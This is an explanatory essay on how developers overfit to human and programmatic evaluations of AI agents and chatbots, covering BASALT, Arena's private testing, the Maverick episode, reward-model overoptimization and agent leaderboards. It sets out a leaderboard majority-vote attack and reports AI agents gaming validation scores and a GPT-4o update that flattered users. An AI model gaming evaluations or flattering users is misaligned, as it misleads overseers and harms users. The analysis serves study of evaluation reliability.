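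Another part may come from the stable tastes of that pool. For example, crowd workers who play Minecraft casually might love very tall waterfalls that experienced builders find crude. A version that always pours its water from the highest ledge would then win even with new judges from the same pool. Judges from a different pool would show that its lead depends on this taste, unless they share it.

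The version may also happen to suit the particular tasks or seeds. If the team always tests in the same 11 landscapes, a version that turns left before taking its picture will do well if the best views there are mostly on the left. Judges from any pool would prefer its pictures, because they are better in those landscapes. The team has to run the agent in new landscapes to find out whether it does well elsewhere. It needs new tasks to expose a skill that works for only one task, such as GoUp's house-building script.

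| What the version has fitted | New judges, same pool, same videos | Different pool, same videos | Same pool, new landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in one set of judgements | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Tastes of the rater pool | Misses it | Exposes it | Misses it |
| Particular landscapes | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |

The team can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the win rate falls from 62 to 58 per cent with new judges from the same pool, to 55 per cent in new landscapes, and to 51 per cent when experienced builders do the judging. Of the original 12-point lead over an even 50 per cent, four points came from luck in the verdicts, three from the landscapes and four from the crowd workers' tastes, which leaves one point. Measuring differences this small would take several thousand comparisons at each step, so a team that can afford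 only one check has to guess which kind of overfitting is most likely.

### The luckiest of many versions

The part due to chance can be calculated. Suppose a developer tries k new versions that are all exactly as good as the old one, so each would win half of its decisive comparisons in the long run. If each version gets n comparisons, its observed win rate has a standard error of

σ = 0.5 / √n.

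The probability that a version scores more than z standard errors above its true level shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2). Among k versions, about k × exp(−z²/2) will be that lucky. Setting this number to one gives the height that the luckiest version should reach, z = √(2 ln k). The expected bias from reporting the best score is therefore roughly

σ × √(2 ln k).

This formula overstates the bias, especially when k is small. The table compares the formula's estimate with the exact average of the highest of k normally distributed scores, and shows the win rate the best version would appear to have.

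| Versions tried | √(2 ln k) | Exact average, in standard errors | Apparent win rate, 100 comparisons each | Apparent win rate, 10,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 53% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 59% | 50.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 66% | 51.6% |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 69% | 51.9% |

Suppose every version of an agent truly wins half the time. If a developer pays for human judgements and tests 20 versions with 100 comparisons each, her best version will appear to win about 59 per cent of the time. If another developer uses a program to score each episode as a win or a loss, and tests 10,000 versions on 10,000 episodes each, her best version will appear to win about 52 per cent. The second developer has tried 500 times as many versions, but her result is inflated by only about a fifth as much. She would have to try more than 10^70 versions to reach 59 per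 cent by luck alone.

So premise 4 is false if it means that the test used fewer times always produces less overfitting. Going from 20 to 10,000 versions only about doubles the bias, while cutting the sample from 10,000 to 100 multiplies it by ten. For 20 versions to produce as little bias as the programmatic test, each would need about 2,350 decisive comparisons, or 47,000 in total.

With a fixed budget, though, the developer does better to test fewer versions. If she spends 2,000 comparisons on 20 versions, the best one's score is inflated by about nine points. If she spends them on four versions, the inflation falls to about two points, and with only one version, selection causes no inflation.

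In practice some versions really are better than others, so it still makes sense to choose the top scorer. Suppose the true win rates of 20 versions vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of five points, and each measured win rate has a standard error of five points. The top scorer will appear to win about 63 per cent of its comparisons, but its true win rate will average between 56 and 57 per cent, so the real improvement is about half what its score suggests.

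Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this problem the winner's curse. They studied cases where developers search for a better prompt by trying candidates on benchmark questions. The winning prompt's score measures how it did on the questions used to select it, but a user needs to know how well the whole procedure, searching and then deploying the result, will do on new questions. In their experiments with 11 openly available language models, the way scores were reported could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one.

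The developer can remove this bias by having new judges compare the winner with the old version again and reporting only the new verdicts. The expected score then equals the true value for that pool and those videos.

### When each score shapes the next version

The calculation above assumes that the developer chooses all her versions in advance. In adaptive evaluation, earlier scores influence what she submits next, and the error can grow much faster.

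*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger of reusing data with a simulation by the statistician Freedman. An analyst starts with variables that have nothing to do with the outcome he wants to predict. He keeps the ones that happen to correlate with it in his data, then uses them to fit a model to the same data. The model's relationships appear statistically significant although none exist.

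Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, turned the same idea into an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Suppose a test consists of n yes/no questions with hidden answers, and the leaderboard shows each submission's score. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. She submits k sets of random guesses.
2. She discards every set that scored below 50 per cent.
3. For each question, she takes the majority answer among the remaining sets and submits the result.

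Each set she keeps agrees with the hidden answers more often than chance, by about 0.4/√n on average. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final submission beats 50 per cent by an amount that grows with √(k/n) while it is small. The table gives approximate scores for a test of 4,000 questions, the size Blum and Hardt used in their experiment.

| Sets of random guesses | Best single set | Majority vote |
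|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.5% | 51.6% |
| 200 | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 5,000 | 52.9% | 73.6% |

All of these submissions would score about 50 per cent on new questions. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the final submission still did no better than random guessing on 8,000 questions that the leaderboard had not used.

Many developers try a long list of small changes, keep the ones that raised the score, and combine them. If most of those changes raised the score only by suiting the test's particular examples, the combination may suit those examples better than any single change did.

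Limiting the number of evaluations matters much more when the error grows with the square root of that number than when a developer just picks the best of her versions. Cutting the number from 1,000 to 10 reduces the square-root error to a tenth, but it only roughly halves the bias from picking the best version, from 3.2 standard errors to 1.5.

### Revealing less with each look

An organiser can also protect a test by revealing less each time. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the developer's previous best. The organiser chooses a step size, say two percentage points, and does the following for each submission:

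1. Compute its score on the hidden test.
2. If the score exceeds the last published score by more than the step size, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it.
3. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

The first submission always gets a published score. A developer might then see this sequence:

| Submission | True score on the hidden test | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 50% |
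| 2 | 51.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 50% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 54% |
| 5 | 55.1% | 54% |
| 6 | 57.3% | 58% |

She cannot tell that the second submission did better than the third, so she can't pick out the slightly better submissions that the majority vote needs. Since scores range from 0 to 100 per cent, the published score can rise by two points only about 50 times, however many versions she submits. This limits how many different sequences of feedback she could see, and therefore how many versions she could build in response.

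Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most proportional to the cube root of ln(kn)/n. When they ran the attack against a variant that sets its own step size, the bias was no larger than chance would produce in the best of k random submissions. They also show that no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(ln k / n), because error of that order can occur even when the developer chooses all her versions in advance.

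Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout applies a similar idea to a developer who has her own training data. The organiser keeps a separate holdout set and compares each version's scores on the training and holdout sets. If the scores are close, the organiser returns the training score, and the developer learns that the version has not overfitted but almost nothing else about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, which also has noise added, the organiser returns the holdout score with random noise. The organiser stops answering after a fixed number of these noisy holdout scores.

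A holdout of n examples can support a number of queries exponential in n, provided that the number of times the developer overfits to her training data grows no faster than about n². The holdout therefore stays reliable for many more queries if she rarely overfits than if she often does.

These guarantees have limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the sample size the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. A human evaluation with 100 comparisons per version has a small sample.

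### Why reused tests have held up

If developers were overfitting as badly as the theory allows, the oldest machine-learning benchmarks should have become useless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on them.

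Accuracy on the new test images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower than on the original ones for CIFAR-10, and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the later models had gained more on the new images than on the old ones. On CIFAR-10, VGG scored 93.0 per cent on the original test and the best model scored 98.4 per cent, a difference of 5.4 points. On the new test they scored 84.9 and 95.5 per cent, a difference of 10.6 points. If years of tuning had only fitted the models to the old images, the difference should have been smaller on the new test.

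Recht and colleagues concede that reusing the test set might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison would not reveal. They think the more likely cause of the drop is a small difference in how people selected the images. To test this, they made three new ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, varying how often crowd workers had agreed that an image matched its label. Every set contained correctly labelled images, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the set with the highest agreement and the set with the lowest.

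In most competitions, the site Kaggle randomly splits the hidden test data into two parts. Entrants see their score on the public part throughout the competition, and their score on the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting from repeated use of the public part. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

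Most of the exceptions had very small tests, or public and private parts that differed systematically. One competition on classifying reviews had 400 public examples and 100 private ones. Another used brain recordings from seven people, with different people in the public and private parts. Human evaluations often have both weaknesses, since they may collect only a few hundred verdicts, from a handful of landscapes or an unusual group of judges.

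Overfitting can also be low on average even when individual competitors overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private data.

One explanation for the generally good results is that researchers behave as if a Ladder were in place, mostly responding to clear improvements on the previous best and ignoring small differences. Another is that the models they try make many of the same mistakes, so thousands of submissions provide far fewer than thousands of separate chances to score well by luck.

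Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related explanation with AI agents that do machine-learning research. On eight datasets, an agent repeatedly changed a model and checked its score on a validation set (examples reserved for making such choices). A second agent received a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. It largely reproduced the first agent's performance without seeing that agent's code or the validation set. A description that short can carry little information about the quirks of particular examples. Agents told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

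The result changed when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on data the agents had never used. Ordinary research may cause little overfitting to a test, but a developer who wants a high score more than a good model can still cause a lot.

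In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of choosing a model's training settings by its test score. They trained 36,000 models and, in each run, compared picking the best of 30 settings by test score with picking it by score on separate validation data. In 48 per cent of the runs on CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same settings, so tuning on the test gained nothing. Tuning on the test inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but for 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main analysis, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed as long as all the models were tuned on the test.

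Fregonara and colleagues drew the 30 settings at random, so their main experiment measures how much luck raises the best of 30 scores. The gain can grow faster when each score shapes the next attempt, but the experiment doesn't measure that. Their advice to report test tuning openly also matters for rankings, because a developer who tunes on the test has an advantage over one who doesn't.

### Why a panel of people is different

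A fixed test set has the same hidden answers for every submission. The majority-vote attack depends on this, because a small advantage discovered in one round is still there in the next. In a human evaluation, new judges do not repeat earlier judges' random lapses, so if the developer combines 100 changes that got lucky verdicts, the next panel has no reason to favour the combination. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) compares testing on new images to recruiting new participants for an experiment in medicine or psychology. Organisers of a human evaluation do this whenever they hire new judges.

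A developer who reports the best of 20 scores from 20 separate panels gets the same nine-point bias as before, because the highest score can be partly luck. Separate panels prevent only the much larger errors that come from repeatedly exploiting the same random mistakes.

The landscapes and the tastes of the pool of judges carry over from one round to the next. A developer who tests many agents on the standing benchmark BEDD gets new human judgments each time, but she can learn what works in its fixed landscapes and against its stored videos of rival agents.

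Developers can learn a pool's strong tastes from few comparisons. If crowd workers choose the taller waterfall in 70 per cent of decisive comparisons, about 47 comparisons will usually reveal that taste, by the calculation used earlier to confirm an improvement. A taste that produces only a 52 per cent win rate would take about 4,900. The high price of judgements therefore does little to stop developers from exploiting strong tastes, though it does protect a benchmark against the exploitation of weak ones.

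Human judges can also give a developer more information per evaluation than a leaderboard does. BASALT's judges compared the agents on several qualities and gave written reasons for their verdicts. A developer could learn directly what to change from a reason such as "the waterfall was too small". If she sees these answers after each round, she may learn more about what this pool of judges prefers from 100 comparisons than from thousands of results that record only wins and losses.

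Theory suggests that detailed feedback weakens a reused test too. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several criteria and let users weight them differently. With one overall score, the number of test examples needed to keep an accurate record of the best model grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With enough criteria, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions, because a submission that is not the best overall may still be the best so far under another weighting, which reveals something new about the test.

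Allouah and Duchi also attacked four sets of language-model tests, using five to ten criteria. Their attacker submitted random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the promising ones by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the attacker falsely took first place in 49 per cent of trials on average. This rose to 95 per cent when the leaderboard also showed the results of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every criterion. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

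Their attack exploits a fixed set of answers, so it would not work the same way on judges who are new each time. It would be more relevant to a developer who repeatedly tests against a stored set of human verdicts, because those verdicts are fixed.

The reassuring studies of Kaggle and ImageNet provide little evidence about overfitting to judges' tastes. Kaggle's public and private examples usually have labels from the same process, so a model that had learned the labellers' habits would do equally well on both. Comparing the two scores would not reveal this, just as bringing in new judges from the same pool would not reveal a shared taste for tall waterfalls.

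### The form of premise 4 that survives

Premise 4 holds when the pool, the set of tasks and the number of judgements per version stay the same. Under those conditions, fewer rounds of evaluation give a developer fewer chances to overfit, whether by picking a version that scored well by luck or by learning the pool's tastes or the quirks of the landscapes.

This is not enough to support the original argument, which compares human evaluation with a programmatic test, because the two rarely use samples of the same size. Human comparisons are expensive, so a developer runs fewer rounds, but she also collects fewer judgements in each round, which makes every score noisier. Human evaluation inflates scores less only if the first effect is larger. With 20 versions and 100 comparisons each, it inflates scores more than a large programmatic test used only to pick the best of 10,000 fixed versions.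 It could inflate them much less than a programmatic test that she queries thousands of times, adapting her agent to the same few examples after every score.

Limiting access to an evaluation protects best against overfitting when each developer can use it only once, with new judges and new landscapes. BASALT's final judging came close to this. No team could tune its agent to the final judges, though the winner may still have been luckier than its rivals. A company that tests many private versions on a public voting leaderboard and publishes only the best score loses this protection, even if people cast every vote.

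## Overfitting to human votes in practice

Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers compare AI models, which makes human judgement cheap enough for developers to use repeatedly. Academic researchers launched it in 2023, and it later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its best-known leaderboard ranks models on conversation, and newer ones cover coding and agents.

### How Arena collects votes

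On Arena, a visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer it. She picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models they were. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not affect the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 50-point lead gives a model a 57 per cent chance of winning a decisive vote, and a 10-point lead gives it 51 per cent.

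A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. At BASALT's price of $4.87 per comparison, those votes would cost nearly $5,000 for one model and about $131,000 for 27 versions of it. Arena's volunteers vote for free. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers.

Unlike BASALT's crowd workers, visitors judge answers to their own requests, so they know what they wanted. But they don't have to check a fact or run a program before voting.

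### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models. An experimental version reached second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that Meta had not made this version available. Arena's operators then tested the released version, and The Decoder (2025) reported on 12 April that it ranked 32nd.

The operators also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder, the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also reproduces, had described an "experimental chat version"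 with a score of 1417.

Meta advertised one model with the score of another, an experimental version. A rule that a score may only be used to advertise the model that earned it would prevent this, but Meta could still have released the experimental version itself. The votes for that version were genuine, and new visitors with the same tastes would probably have liked it too.

The Decoder cautions that score differences on Arena are often marginal, so the fall of 30 places may exaggerate the gap between the versions. The ranks also don't show whether the experimental version was worse at anything else.

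### Testing 27 versions in private

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta in March alone, just before the Llama 4 release. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images, 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear unusually rarely.

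Developers learned how their private versions scored, but Arena published scores only for models that became publicly available. Meta could therefore have released the version voters liked best and left the other 26 scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues could not see those scores, so they estimated the advantage of choosing the best version in other ways.

In a simulation of versions with an average score of 1200, the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. The paper's summary is inconsistent with this, giving about 100 points for only 10 versions. The gain depends on how much the versions differ in score. A 50-point gain from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points.

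The researchers also submitted pairs of Cohere's own models to Arena:

| Models submitted | Higher score | Lower score | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 | 1052 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 | 1059 | 9 |

The scores had margins of error of 18 to 29 points. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the gap between the identical copies has a standard error of about 15 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of 17. A developer who published only the higher score would still gain four places without improving the model. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

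### Training on the voters' requests

Developers can also learn what Arena's visitors ask from the data they receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent.

Past requests to Arena are useful because visitors repeat them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 and found that removing duplicates cut the number of requests by about a fifth on average. They also found that 7.3 per cent of December's requests reappeared word for word in January. Arena's test therefore changes less from month to month than one might expect from its open format.

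To measure how much this data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different amounts of it. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
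|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The MMLU scores only modestly support this. Training on conversations would not be expected to teach a model much chemistry or law, so its answers could become more useful without its exam score rising. People also did not judge the ArenaHard answers, although Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. That correlation might be weaker for models trained on Arena's requests.

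### Arena's reply and the rules since

Arena replied that the simulation's figures came from a spread its designers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer who tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points from luck, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. The best-of-k calculation gives a similar figure, about 14 points for 50 equally good versions. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points.

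Arena also objected to three other parts of the paper:

- The scores of the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so they were not evidence of a real difference. This is correct, but a developer can still benefit from publishing the luckier score.
- ArenaHard uses a fixed set of requests and a model judge, so the training experiment did not measure performance on Arena. This is also correct, and nobody in the dispute reported repeating the experiment with Arena's voters.
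- Open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of activity and not 8.8 per cent. The difference is mainly one of definition. The version of the paper described here counts fully open-source models separately from those that only publish their weights, and its two shares add up to 38.6 per cent.

On fairness, Arena said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues respond in their paper that Cohere had launched no private versions before their experiments. They believe only some developers knew that private testing was available.

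Arena had first answered that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison replied that this missed the paper's most interesting point, because a company could still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest.

Arena's operators argue that this testing is beneficial because it helps developers find their best models, and in a later post LMArena calls optimising models for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". They are right if the goal is to please Arena's visitors, apart from a small bias due to luck. But if the votes are meant to measure accuracy or usefulness, a developer can raise its score by finding where voters' tastes differ from those qualities, and collecting new votes from the same visitors will not reveal the problem.

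Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit how many private versions each developer could test at a time, for example to three. Arena adopted neither proposal. Under its April 2026 policy, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several private versions and withdraw them during testing, and Arena shares each version's results and conversations privately with its developer.

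The main change addresses the effect of luck on scores. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a privately tested model carries a "preliminary" label until it collects enough new votes. If the old votes still count, an equal number of new ones would halve the bias from luck. Arena also now removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns and keeps a public list of retired models. A developer who offers early access on Arena before a full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

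### What voters reward

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), one of Arena's own analyses, examined how an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists related to winning. Length had by far the strongest effect.

Their method, style control, adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the log-odds that model A beats model B become

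log-odds = r − s + γz,

where r and s are the models' ratings, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ is the advantage that voters give to longer answers. Dividing by the combined length means that 20 extra words matter a lot after a 20-word answer and very little after a 500-word one. Fitting the model to all the contests estimates γ along with the ratings.

Suppose A's answers are always three times as long as B's, so z is 0.5, and A wins 60 per cent of the time. That win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. If γ is 0.5, length accounts for 0.25 of this, leaving a rating gap of 0.155. The model therefore predicts that A would win only 54 per cent of contests between answers of equal length.

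When Li and colleagues applied all four controls, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

These corrections can be too strong, because some longer answers really are better. For example, a step-by-step answer to a math problem may be both longer and more likely to be correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality with their data, and propose experiments that vary length and formatting at random.

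Style control also corrects only for the features somebody has thought to include. Arena later added controls for emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to classify how positive each answer sounded. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a model to insult them. With the new controls, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

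About 100 decisive comparisons would usually reveal a preference as strong as 64 per cent, and Arena collects many times that number for each model. A developer who keeps releasing the version with the most votes may end up with a cheerful, long-winded model even if she never looks for the preference.

The operators have also had to correct for effects in new kinds of votes. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. It found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. It added both effects to its rating formula. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as answer length and formatting.

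Correcting for style does not make voters better at spotting mistakes. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating different qualities separately made model judges more accurate about facts but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that combines people's preferences with a measure of factual accuracy.

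### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in late April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model's responses were aimed at pleasing users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

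ChatGPT users can rate any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI added these ratings to the training rewards for this update. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not attribute the problem to the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

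Before the release, OpenAI offered the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, among other things, so the test partly repeated the signal used to train the model. The trial users also came from the same public whose reactions were used in training, so adding more of them would not have revealed a shared taste for flattery.

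OpenAI's own expert testers also spent time talking to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its other automatic tests looked good. It trusted the users' response over the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may regret it a month later, but her rating has already gone into the training data. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for flattery, and let experts' concerns block a release even when trials with users look good.

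The GPT-4o case involved training rather than a public ranking, but it is good evidence that having many judges is not enough to prevent overfitting. The feedback came from a huge number of real users, yet OpenAI learned more about the fault from a few experts' unease than from the users' approval.

### How far a developer can push a reward model

A developer who has collected enough votes can train a reward model to predict them, then query it as often as she likes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly against such predictions. Others had often seen the effect, but measuring it carefully would have taken too many human judgements.

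They therefore used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and called its score the "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small reward model's score and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score eventually fell while the small model's score kept rising.

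One way to improve the answers is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a request, and the small reward model picks the one it rates highest. A larger n moves the chosen answers further from what the language model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is

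KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Taking d as the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly further optimisation destroys it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value when d = α/β. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these scores:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
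|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer with this reward model should stop at about 150 answers, but she cannot tell this from the reward model's score alone.

For reinforcement learning, where the language model itself changes, the formula is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose both formulas because they fitted the data. They then tested the best-of-n formula by fitting it to results for up to 1,000 answers and successfully predicting the results for 60,000.

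Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, far fewer than Arena collects, the reward models did hardly better than chance.

New feedback should also help. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under reinforcement learning, training a new reward model in each of k rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold score, so each doubling of k would add the same amount. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds.

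Since the final judge was a model, the experiment could not measure errors in human judgement. The gold score fell because the small reward model was a poor imitation of the larger one. On Arena, the voters correspond to the gold model, so a developer who overtrained her model would see its score fall and could return to an earlier version. The experiment does not show what happens when a model accurately learns what voters prefer, but they prefer the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues identify this omission as the main limitation of their work.

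Later measurements also used models instead of people to judge the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, but GPT-4 was the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, fitted a new law closely to their data, with a large reward model as the final judge. The recent evidence from people, such as the GPT-4o update and the experiment in which Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers, does not provide such a curve.

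### From chatbots to agents

Users can often test an agent's work, for example by clicking the buttons on a website or opening a spreadsheet, so a cheerful tone should matter less than it does in conversation. But a user may read only the agent's summary, and a long, confident summary could win approval for work she hasn't inspected. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers missed most of the silent defects in an agent's code and were usually confident in the code. Approval from an agent's user may therefore be little better as evidence of quality than a vote for a chatbot.

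Judging an agent also takes longer, so votes are scarcer and luck matters more. *Computer Agent Arena* (ICLR 2026) let people compare agents that operate a computer, and collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents. Each agent took part in an average of about 367 comparisons, close to the figure for BASALT. If a developer tested 20 equally good agents with that many decisive votes each, luck would raise the top score by about 34 points on Arena's scale. With 3,000 votes each, luck would raise it by about 12.

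Since June 2026, Arena has run a leaderboard for agents that measures more than which of two results people choose. According to Arena, one measure is whether the user finally approves or disapproves of the work on each task. Another counts a task as a success if the user's messages contain more praise than complaints. The GPT-4o episode is a reason to be wary of both, since an agent might earn praise by being agreeable.

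Other measures on the leaderboard use code and model judges to interpret what happened in a session, and they have had flaws like those of programmatic rewards. The steerability score originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake as soon as the user pointed it out. An agent that fixed nine of its ten mistakes would therefore score 90 per cent, far above the zero given to an agent that made only one mistake but didn't fix it. In September 2026, Arena changed the formula to give credit for getting things right the first time. Two weeks later, it replaced a measure of how quickly agents recovered from failed commands, which had given no credit to agents whose commands never failed.

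These were faults in the scoring, and Arena did not report that any developer had exploited them. There is very little evidence on whether developers overfit to votes about agents. Singh and colleagues excluded Arena's coding leaderboards from their count of private versions, and the agent leaderboard opened more than a year after their survey.

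## Cheaper substitutes and rules that limit overfitting

The cheapest way to use human judgement is to collect it once and reuse it. On a test with fixed questions, such as labelling images, people can record the right answers, and a program can then score any number of submissions. This doesn't work for an agent that builds waterfalls, because each new version behaves in new ways that the stored judgements don't cover. BEDD's stored comparisons, which Milani and colleagues call a "fixed, preliminary leaderboard", cover only the agents already evaluated.

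To score new behaviour without hiring anyone, a developer needs a model that imitates human judges. Running it thousands of times costs little, but its mistakes stay the same from one run to the next, so she can overfit to them as she would to a fixed set of answers.

### Predicting what people would say

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, trained six classifiers to judge how human-like an agent looks as it moves towards a goal in a 3D video game. Human verdicts were too expensive to use for training, so the researchers labelled each recording by whether a person or an agent had been playing and trained the classifiers to tell the two apart. They compared the classifiers with 60 people, who each watched ten pairs of videos and from each pair chose the video more likely to show a human player.

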